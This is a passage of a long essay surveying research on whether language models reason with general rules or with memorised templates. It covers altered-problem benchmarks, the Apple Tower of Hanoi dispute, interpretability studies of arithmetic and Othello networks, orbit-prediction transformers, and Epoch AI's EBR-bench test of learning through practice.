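With 200 problems in each set, the standard error is 3.35 percentage points, so the 6-point drop is 1.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. With 1,000 problems in each set, the standard error is 1.5 points and the same drop is 4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries.

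A larger test makes it clearer that accuracy fell, but not why. A model that always uses the right method but makes a mistake in 3.5 per cent of its steps would get 90 per cent of three-step problems right (0.965³) and 84 per cent of five-step problems (0.965⁵). If the researchers' changes happened to add two steps to each three-step problem, accuracy would fall by the same amount for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

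Testing people on the same problems helps to show whether a model's score falls because the altered problems are harder. If people's scores fall by a similar amount, that is probably the reason. If people do equally well on both sets and the model does not, difficulty is a less likely explanation, although people and models may find different things hard.

### Changed names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this kind, in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

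Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. If a question is hard for a model, the model will probably miss many of that question's 50 variants, so the 5,000 variants are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, which roughly measures how many digits a model has to handle. Accounting for this explained the drop in half of the eight remaining cases. In five of the eight, the drop was also no longer significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried, such as asking for a short program instead of a worked answer.

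A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. But the retest removes most of the support for a general claim about language models, and the larger numbers clearly made the altered problems harder as well as different.

Golsefid used the same 100 questions to create 4,473 tests of increasing severity, and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. The stronger models coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and changes of layout. All four did badly when the question had an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing this out. They also did badly when Golsefid added instructions that contradicted the task. That result is harder to interpret, since developers train models to follow instructions, and a model that obeys "ignore the above" may still be able to solve the problem.

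The models in these two studies are all out of date. School problems with changed numbers are also no longer a demanding test for the leading models, which now solve open problems in mathematics.

### Premises that make the familiar answer wrong

In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that models did much worse on counterfactual versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine, than on the usual versions. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result after reinforcement learning. When problems introduced rules that contradict known facts, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and the model tended to repeat those facts instead of applying the new rules.

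Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave altered problems to both models and people. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday.

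Nine models answered every item ten times. A hundred people each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The overall scores are nearly equal, so reporting only the total would have hidden the difference. People found the altered riddles much easier, so it is unlikely that the models failed on them because they were harder. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 per cent came from inventing a trick.

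Fascendini and colleagues also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The model with the best recall reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they remembered better, but less likely to solve its altered version. This matches the table's prediction for a stored answer or template, and is hard to explain by general ability, which should help with both versions.

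However, the researchers ran all the models without their extended reasoning mode, which can greatly affect results. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test of long logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 82 of 300 puzzles with that mode and one without it. The same model had one of the largest drops on altered riddles, but Gemini 3.1 Pro read most of the altered riddles literally and averaged 91 per cent across both kinds. The study therefore shows that models often answer from the familiar pattern when they don't use extended reasoning, but it doesn't show that all models must do so.

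Newer models have learned to handle some of these traps. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense trick questions, GPT-4o Mini spotted 7 per cent of false premises, while Claude Opus 4.6 spotted all of them. But for questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, the best score was 73 per cent.

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a subtler version of the problem. Models had to find the assignment that best fitted 24 constraints. The best one satisfied 23, and an alternative that made more biological sense satisfied 22. When the researchers stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best assignment in 90 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96 per cent. When they presented the problem as science, Claude chose the alternative in 71 per cent of cases. Removing the scientific framing cut this to 2 per cent. The tested GPT models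 were less sensitive to the framing.

Claude could clearly solve the underlying problem, so it failed to apply a method it had. But some of these choices may not have been mistakes, because a biologist who distrusts one surprising measurement might also prefer the rival. That is a good reason to give these items to biologists too.

### Longer problems and the dispute over Apple's puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so researchers can lengthen the problem by adding disks without changing the rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers asked reasoning models to write out every move for this and three other puzzles.

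Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 5 disks, which needs 31 moves, but almost always failed with 8 or more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that such models fail to develop general reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the apparent collapse came from the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, far more than a model with a limit of 64,000 can write. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several models handled 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be together, has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat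 that holds three. The original study had counted these cases as failures.

Apple's researchers accepted some of this. Their revised paper leaves out the larger river crossings and Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks. But output limits cannot explain the failures with 8 disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early to avoid a long answer. That explanation doesn't fit the errors very well, because with 8 disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, when the model was still writing.

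Later experiments partly support both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that token limits were not the main cause of failure in tests with up to 8 disks and a 30,000-token limit. But on the river crossing puzzle, Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs when the boat was large enough. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three people, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

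Random errors at a steady rate do not explain the Tower of Hanoi results. A model that made an error once every 40 moves would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks less than half the time, yet Claude almost always completed them. Claude also got further with 10 disks, to around move 100, than with 8. This unevenness looks more like the result of some cases being familiar and others unfamiliar. Apple's researchers suggest a similar explanation for the river crossing puzzle, where Claude went wrong after about four moves, perhaps because the web contains few worked examples.

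Correct programs written by a model are not decisive evidence that it has learned a rule either. Apple's researchers object that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory. A better test would change a rule of the Tower of Hanoi, for instance by banning moves between two of the pegs, and then ask the model for a program. Unless that variant is also well known, a correct program would be unlikely to come from memory.

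People also lose track when solving puzzles in text alone. A commenter on *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* tried Sotala's sliding puzzle without drawing or copying anything. They repeatedly forgot where pieces were and once confused the current position with the target, but they noticed each mistake and eventually found the 15-move solution. Another reader objected that the commenter, unlike a model, could still see the board in two dimensions. One attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that catching mistakes matters more than making fewer of them.

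Models have since become much better at long puzzles. According to *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, models from before late 2024 solved almost none of its puzzles, o3 solved 3 per cent in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 per cent about a year later. The point at which models failed in 2025 was therefore not a fixed limit of the technology.

### Searching for the hardest variants

Most studies test a random sample of variants, which can miss the ones a model is most likely to get wrong. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for those variants. They used 300 templates for problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering, including the shrimp problem. Their method changes one slot at a time, such as the number of shrimps, and keeps the changes that move the model's internal activity furthest from its activity when responding to variants it got right.

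The resulting drops in accuracy were up to five times as large as those from random variants. The seven models were older open ones, with 3 to 72 billion weights, so the drops may be different in size for current systems. But the study shows how much a random sample can overstate reliability. An average score of 90 per cent could mean occasional errors across all the variants or complete failure on a particular tenth of them.

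To tell these apart, researchers have to look at what the hard variants have in common. In one example that Mondorf and colleagues examined, the model mostly made small arithmetic errors on variants of medium difficulty, which a model with the right rule could also make. On the hardest variants, it often didn't use the correct method at all, which suggests that its ability to apply the method depended on the numbers. In Go, the same kind of search found failures with an obvious common cause, the rings of stones.

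Searching for variants that a model fails also makes the comparison with people unfair if only the model is searched this way. A student would look unreliable too if tested on the numbers that student finds hardest. The fairest design would search for the hardest variants for both the model and people, or give people the variants the model failed and see whether they find them harder than the originals.

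### Puzzles that developers can repair

Sotala called the failures reported in his post strong evidence that language models need new breakthroughs to reach human-level general intelligence. Yet he said that later models' success at the same tasks would provide "zero evidence" that they could reach that level, because developers could have read his post and trained the models on those tasks.

A simple calculation supports most of this, though it sounds like a way to avoid ever being wrong. Suppose that, without special training, a model that generalises well solves such a puzzle 90 per cent of the time and a model that relies on templates solves it 30 per cent of the time. Someone who initially considers the two kinds of model equally likely should, after seeing a success, be 75 per cent confident that the model generalises well.

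Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the developer trained the model on the puzzle, and that this guarantees success. The chances of success become

good generalisation: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

templates: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93

A success now raises confidence in good generalisation only from 50 to 52 per cent. A failure would still lower it to 12.5 per cent, because a model that fails cannot have had special training. So once a puzzle is public, failure can be strong evidence against good generalisation even though success is only very weak evidence for it. Success provides no evidence only if the model is certain to have been trained on the puzzle.

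That was not the case for all of Sotala's puzzles. Readers reported that OpenAI's o1 solved the sliding puzzle, which Sotala had not tried on o1, by writing a search program. OpenAI had previewed o1 in 2024, before Sotala published the puzzle in 2025, so o1 is very unlikely to have been trained on it. o1's success is evidence that at least one model of the time could find a suitable method, but it is not much evidence about the other tasks on his list.

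Researchers can test Sotala's broader prediction without his original puzzles. He expected models to keep improving on benchmarks and on tasks with checkable answers, while still failing at simple things outside their training. If he is right, new models should fail fresh puzzles about as often as their predecessors did, even after they master the old ones. That failure rate should fall if generalisation is improving. Finding a new failure would not settle the question, because a determined critic can find one in any system, including a person.

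### What unpublished and preregistered tests could settle

Song, Han and Goodman (2026) write in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that research on these failures usually begins with a simple test that exposes a glaring failure, and that larger studies then check how general it is. This is a good way to discover weaknesses, but failures chosen because they are striking cannot show how common failure is.

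An unpublished test can measure how models do on new problems, if the test writers write the problems before seeing how any model does on them and keep them from developers. Sotala quotes someone who had kept a private set of ten logic puzzles for about two years. DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini solved three. The puzzle writer thought most smart readers would solve all ten, but had never tested anyone, so the scores show that the puzzles were hard for these models but not that people would find them easy. Ten puzzles are also too few to detect anything but a very large change.

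Test problems are also hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs on a company's computers, researchers have to send it the problems, and the company could in principle keep them. The safest approach is to use each set of problems once, write a new set for the next model, and check that the sets are equally hard by comparing people's scores on them.

Preregistration means publishing the predictions, the scoring method and the planned analysis before collecting the results. It prevents researchers from choosing afterwards whichever comparison looks best. In the riddle study, for example, Fascendini and colleagues had registered one correct answer for each item, but then found that some items had other valid answers. They switched to a more lenient scoring method and reported both sets of results. Lenient scoring raised people's accuracy on genuine riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent, but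 under both methods models did better than people on genuine riddles and worse on altered ones.

A convincing test would pair each familiar problem with an altered version, use enough independent pairs, give the same problems to people, and allow models their full reasoning time. The results could settle whether models still answer from familiar patterns more often than people do, and whether that tendency is shrinking with each new generation of models.

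These tests could not establish how far a problem lies outside a model's training distribution. One of Sotala's readers, who had spent months on the question, found no principled way to measure this for a model that has absorbed a large share of human knowledge. A problem that looks new to its author may resemble thousands of passages in the training text. Even a model with a perfect score might therefore be relying on a very large collection of templates, although that explanation becomes less plausible as the problems become more varied.

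### From practice environments to real work

All these tests are still puzzles with known answers. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that the gap between practice and real work explains why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap, where "sim" is short for simulation.

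The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to a real robot without any changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to teach this way. Unlike a floor, a hammer shifts in the hand, and a small error in the simulated forces can produce a grip that works only in the simulation. More simulated practice would not help, because the feedback would be based on the same inaccurate forces, and even a robot that learned them exactly could fail with a real hammer.

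Lee thinks programming and mathematics are like walking. A program behaves the same way in training as in use, and proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof in either setting. Most other office work involves clients, colleagues and events that no one can simulate accurately. He therefore doubts that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028, though many people expect it to.

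His argument fits the pattern of recent progress, but that doesn't show how much of the pattern the gap explains. Professions also differ in how quickly they adopt new tools and how easy their results are to check. An exact simulation is not enough for good generalisation, since KataGo was trained under the real rules of Go and still had a blind spot that a beginner could exploit.

Tests with altered problems cannot measure the sim-to-real gap if the problems are still simulated. Researchers would need to test models on tasks from actual jobs, such as handling a client who changes their mind halfway through, and compare the results with scores in the simulation. People should do the same tasks, because new graduates also find that their courses did not prepare them for everything. Graduates keep learning on the job, so a fair test would have to last long enough to show whether the model does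 too.

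## Looking inside the network for a rule

Two networks with the same score may use different procedures. Researchers can infer those procedures from the networks' answers to altered problems. They can also look inside a network, because they can record and change any number it computes.

Researchers look for the parts of the network that are active on a task, alter those parts, and check whether the answers change as expected. Suppose a model has to complete "226 − 68 =". The researchers also run it on "21 + 17 =" and save the activity of each part. They then repeat the subtraction, but replace one part's activity with its saved activity from the addition. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that part helps to determine the answer. This method is called activation patching.

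### Many small rules for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) applied it to four open language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. Each problem had a single operation, and the model had to answer in one token, without writing any working. Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, computed the answer in the second half of its layers. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce it.

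Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. No single rule determines the answer, but the neurons' effects on the scores add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of 150 to 180, another raises those of 130 to 165, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three.

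The researchers could classify 91 per cent of the most important neurons in this way. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems generally fell less. On average, more of these neurons applied to a problem the model got wrong than to one it got right, so a shortage of rules did not explain its errors. But the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

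Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training. The earliest version they analysed already relied on rules of this kind, and further training gradually built up the final set. In the small networks that learned modular addition, a general procedure eventually replaced the stored answers, but nothing similar happened in Pythia-6.9B.

Later work suggests that models use the same neurons for arithmetic in different forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small group of neurons was important in all three formats. Even so, the largest model, with 8 billion weights, got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in word problems. When this model got an addition or subtraction wrong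 in symbols but right in another format, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in shared neurons, not from separate mechanisms. But the activity they copied came from late in the network during a correct attempt at the same sum, so it may simply have carried over the finished answer. Only 31 per cent of the shared neurons followed the same kinds of rule in every format.

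*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reports a similar overlap in five models between the connections used for sums written in digits and those used for sums written in words. The models used a different set of connections when they only had to spell out an expression without calculating it.

### One sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable copy of part of the model, with 30 million units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They found that the model does the addition along two paths at the same time.

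| Path | What it detects in the numbers | How it combines them | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | One number is near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Exact | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | 6 + 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. Neither path carries a 1, yet when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the carrying method taught at school. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it uses that method.

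Claude adds two-digit numbers with the shortcut described earlier, combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit. It also uses parts of this shortcut outside written sums. The feature for 6 + 9 responds in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It also responds in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* counts its volumes from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model changed the year to 1998.

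A template for written sums would not cover journal dates, so the feature's use there is real transfer, although the feature covers only one entry in an addition table. It is unclear how common such cases are. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### The board inside an Othello network

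In the board game Othello, a legal move traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of random legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. More than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal.

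To find out whether OthelloGPT keeps track of the board, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that reads information from the network's activity. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews these experiments. The simplest probes labelled fewer than 80 per cent of squares correctly when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", but over 99 per cent when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty".

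A probe shows only that the information is present, and a complicated probe might be computing the board itself. Changing the network's internal board gives stronger evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Li's team changed a piece on it, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board from seven other language models trained on Othello, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

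OthelloGPT seems to construct its internal board from many local rules, so the board may not be the sign of understanding it appears to be. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, describes one of these rules. If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. The post also identifies 610 neurons that detect patterns that make a particular move legal.

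Singh and colleagues found that short logical rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the probability of a move on the outer squares fell by 6.2 percentage points if that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 if a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the network's choices but explain only part of what it does.

### One rule applied in many places

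A reader of the LessWrong post objected that a proper algorithm would also look like a mass of local checks if a network ran it in parallel. For example, a parallel circuit for addition can check, for each column, whether some column further right adds up to ten or more while every column in between adds up to nine. If so, it adds a carry. For two ten-digit numbers this takes 55 separate checks, which look unrelated but together give the same result as carrying from right to left.

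The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the checks, and in Othello it can. By the post's count, 1,036 patterns make a move legal. Each has a new piece at one end, one of the player's pieces at the other, and at least one square in between. A row of eight squares has 42 such arrangements, counting both directions, so the rows and columns have 672 in total and the diagonals have another 364.

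A network that detected all 1,036 patterns could therefore identify every legal move on a standard board, even if its internal workings looked untidy. A large set of small rules can cover every case when the number of cases is limited. But a ten-by-ten board has 2,256 patterns, and the network would have no detectors for the new ones. A person who knows the rule could play on the larger board immediately.

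Arithmetic in language models may also have a short description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Height along the helix can represent a number's size, and position around it repeating properties such as the last digit. The models combine the helices for two numbers into one for their sum, much as the small networks combined angles. At some layers, a helix with nine parameters fitted the model's activity better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

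A neuron that responds to one part of such a helix could look like a rule for results that end in 8 or lie between 150 and 180, so the two accounts may describe the same calculation at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied all four operations, are more doubtful. They found many other kinds of rule, so they regard earlier evidence of this kind as only part of a more complicated mechanism.

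### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A network can also learn a compact rule that is the wrong one for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens, to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

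Newton's law of gravity says that the force between a planet and its star is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. A model that had learned this law while predicting orbits should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces.

The researchers gave the trained model 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

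That comparison gave the simple method information that the transformer had to infer, and a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. But the researchers included two true forces from each test orbit in the training examples, so the transformer only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again did not recover Newton's law.

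A smaller test covered o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most predictions of the other forces were poor. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so here they failed to recognise when to use it, as people often fail to see that a story they know would help them solve a problem.

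*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the transformer failed to learn the law. Part of the problem was how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was badly distorted.

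Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned a rule, but it was the one that the astronomer Johannes Kepler found before Newton, that planets move in ellipses. To get Newton's version, they had to limit how much of the orbit the network could see. For a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

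A network given only two positions needs the acceleration, which depends on the force, to predict the next one. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The researchers used probes to measure how accurately they could read from the network the quantities that describe the force and those that describe the ellipse.

| Positions the network could see | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
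|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that fitted ellipses also predicted orbits better, because noise affected it less. Further feedback on orbits would therefore not favour a switch to calculating forces. Kepler's rule generalises well to new orbits but helps little in calculating forces, so a network can learn a real rule and still fail when the task changes. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and did not repeat the test of learning forces from a few examples.

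Vafa and colleagues also had more encouraging results with Othello, where they trained networks to identify which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves got 95.6 per cent right, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. But the networks they tested tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Training to predict the next legal move gives no feedback that distinguishes such boards.

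### Which documents a model draws on

Another way to look for a procedure is to trace it back to the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how a model's answer would change if a given pretraining document had counted for more in training. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For reasoning questions they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve such problems, with a formula or code. The same document also tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type.

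This is good evidence against memorised answers, but it doesn't show whether the network learned a template or a rule. A network could learn either from a worked solution, and either would make one document useful for many similar questions.

Models often do better when a prompt tells them to think "step by step". In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced that phrase with "duck duck goose" in part of the training data for an open model, Olmo-3-7B. After 10 billion tokens of training, "duck duck goose" raised accuracy to a similar level. The phrase apparently works because it came with worked reasoning in the training data, regardless of its meaning. This doesn't explain how general the model's reasoning is.

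### Disorganised representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that ordinary training tends to leave a network's knowledge badly organised, even when its answers are excellent. It proposes that networks often split one concept among disconnected parts and tie together concepts that should be independent, a pattern it calls a fractured entangled representation. The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by conventional training. Both kinds drew the same picture, but the evolved networks were much better organised inside.

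If a network stores one idea in several disconnected places, feedback that corrects one copy may leave the others unchanged. The network trained on invented facts had a similar problem, because it needed a second copy of a fact to use that fact as a second step. By contrast, Claude uses the same 6 + 9 feature for sums, tables and citations.

It is hard to say how common disorganisation is in large models. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, says that the mechanism behind disorganisation is still poorly understood and that there are few well-organised networks for comparison. Drawing one picture is also an unusual task, because it involves no new cases where better organisation could help the network.

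### From mechanism to generalisation

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that improving models' mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and network design. Their experiments don't fully support this, because they tested only arithmetic that the model answers immediately, without writing out steps. A reasoning model can write down each column and carry, or write a program. It may then follow a general procedure while using small rules for each step, as a person uses a memorised addition table. The researchers also note that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

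An untidy mechanism doesn't distinguish models from people either. Kisako and colleagues describe patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still do arithmetic, and brain scans in which mathematics and language mostly used different regions. They found a similar separation in the language models they tested. But the studies of people show where the brain does arithmetic, not the steps it takes. Nobody has traced 36 + 59 through a person's neurons as Anthropic did in Claude, so a person's method might look just as untidy.

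Results from small networks may not apply to larger ones. A network trained only on modular addition can devote all its weights to one neat procedure, while a language model also needs its weights for many other tasks. Nikankin and colleagues reported similar results for a model with 70 billion weights, so greater size did not produce a neat procedure in that case. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may unify some of their knowledge.

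There is evidence that a strong chess network has learned a more general method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. It had therefore learned to look ahead within a single calculation, though not necessarily in every position.

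Evidence from inside a network is most useful when it predicts particular mistakes. If Claude adds by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, a bad estimate should give answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten, even when there is nothing to carry. For 31 + 52, it could produce 73 instead of 83. Someone using the school method could not get 73 by mishandling a carry. Researchers could collect many such wrong answers from people and models and check whether they match the proposed mechanism.

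## Learning unfamiliar tasks and making discoveries

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built EBR-bench to test whether models get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. A model plays the same part of the board game Earthborne Rangers several times and can take notes as it goes. Its weights stay fixed, so it can carry lessons from one game to the next only in its prompt or notes.

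### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch chose a game that is fairly obscure, so that models would be unlikely to know it from training, and that relies more on cards and text than on pictures. An experienced player needs two to four hours for the part that Epoch uses, and mastering it can take dozens of games.

Epoch AI published the first results in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 30 games each, and only the last six counted towards their scores. None improved, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player completed.

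Their main weakness was a mechanism called fatigue. Obstacles and hostile animals remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. The models also experimented very little. Choosing a better starting deck can double the best possible score, but every model used its favourite type of deck in at least half of its practice games. Even a strategy guide by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. (A more detailed guide later helped them more.)

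Epoch concluded that models were still fairly limited by their training distributions. Newer models overturned part of this picture within about three months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the page that documents the test, Epoch now measures learning by comparing two kinds of run:

learning score = best of the last two games in a run of ten − best of two games with no practice

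In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch later found that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do.

The people in that comparison are a small and unusual group. Epoch recruited 15 from its researchers' personal and professional networks, paid them $30 an hour with bonuses for high scores, and used the results of the 13 who did not drop out early. Some had played the game before. Epoch also measures their learning differently, by subtracting their best score in the first two games from their best in the last two. People knew that the early games would not count, which may have lowered their starting scores and inflated their improvement.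 In that case, the gap between the models and people is smaller than it appears. But with only 13 people, the human average is too uncertain to support a precise ranking.

A model can score highly on EBR-bench without learning, because it may start out strong. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed every objective in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used it too. Earlier models had played the card without making full use of it. Epoch has since banned it because it let players skip the fatigue management and route planning that the game is supposed to test.

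Generality Labs, which audited the July version for Epoch, found that models filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It also thought the set-up held the models back. Changing how much text a model could accumulate before it had to condense it changed GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by 12, in opposite directions. So some of the early failures may have come from the way Epoch ran the models.

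People and models both play ten games here, which makes this one of the fairest available comparisons of how they learn from practice. It also tests the kind of learning on the job that Patel considers missing from current models. But ten games provide far less practice than a career does, and Epoch dropped its 18-game runs because the extra practice had little effect.

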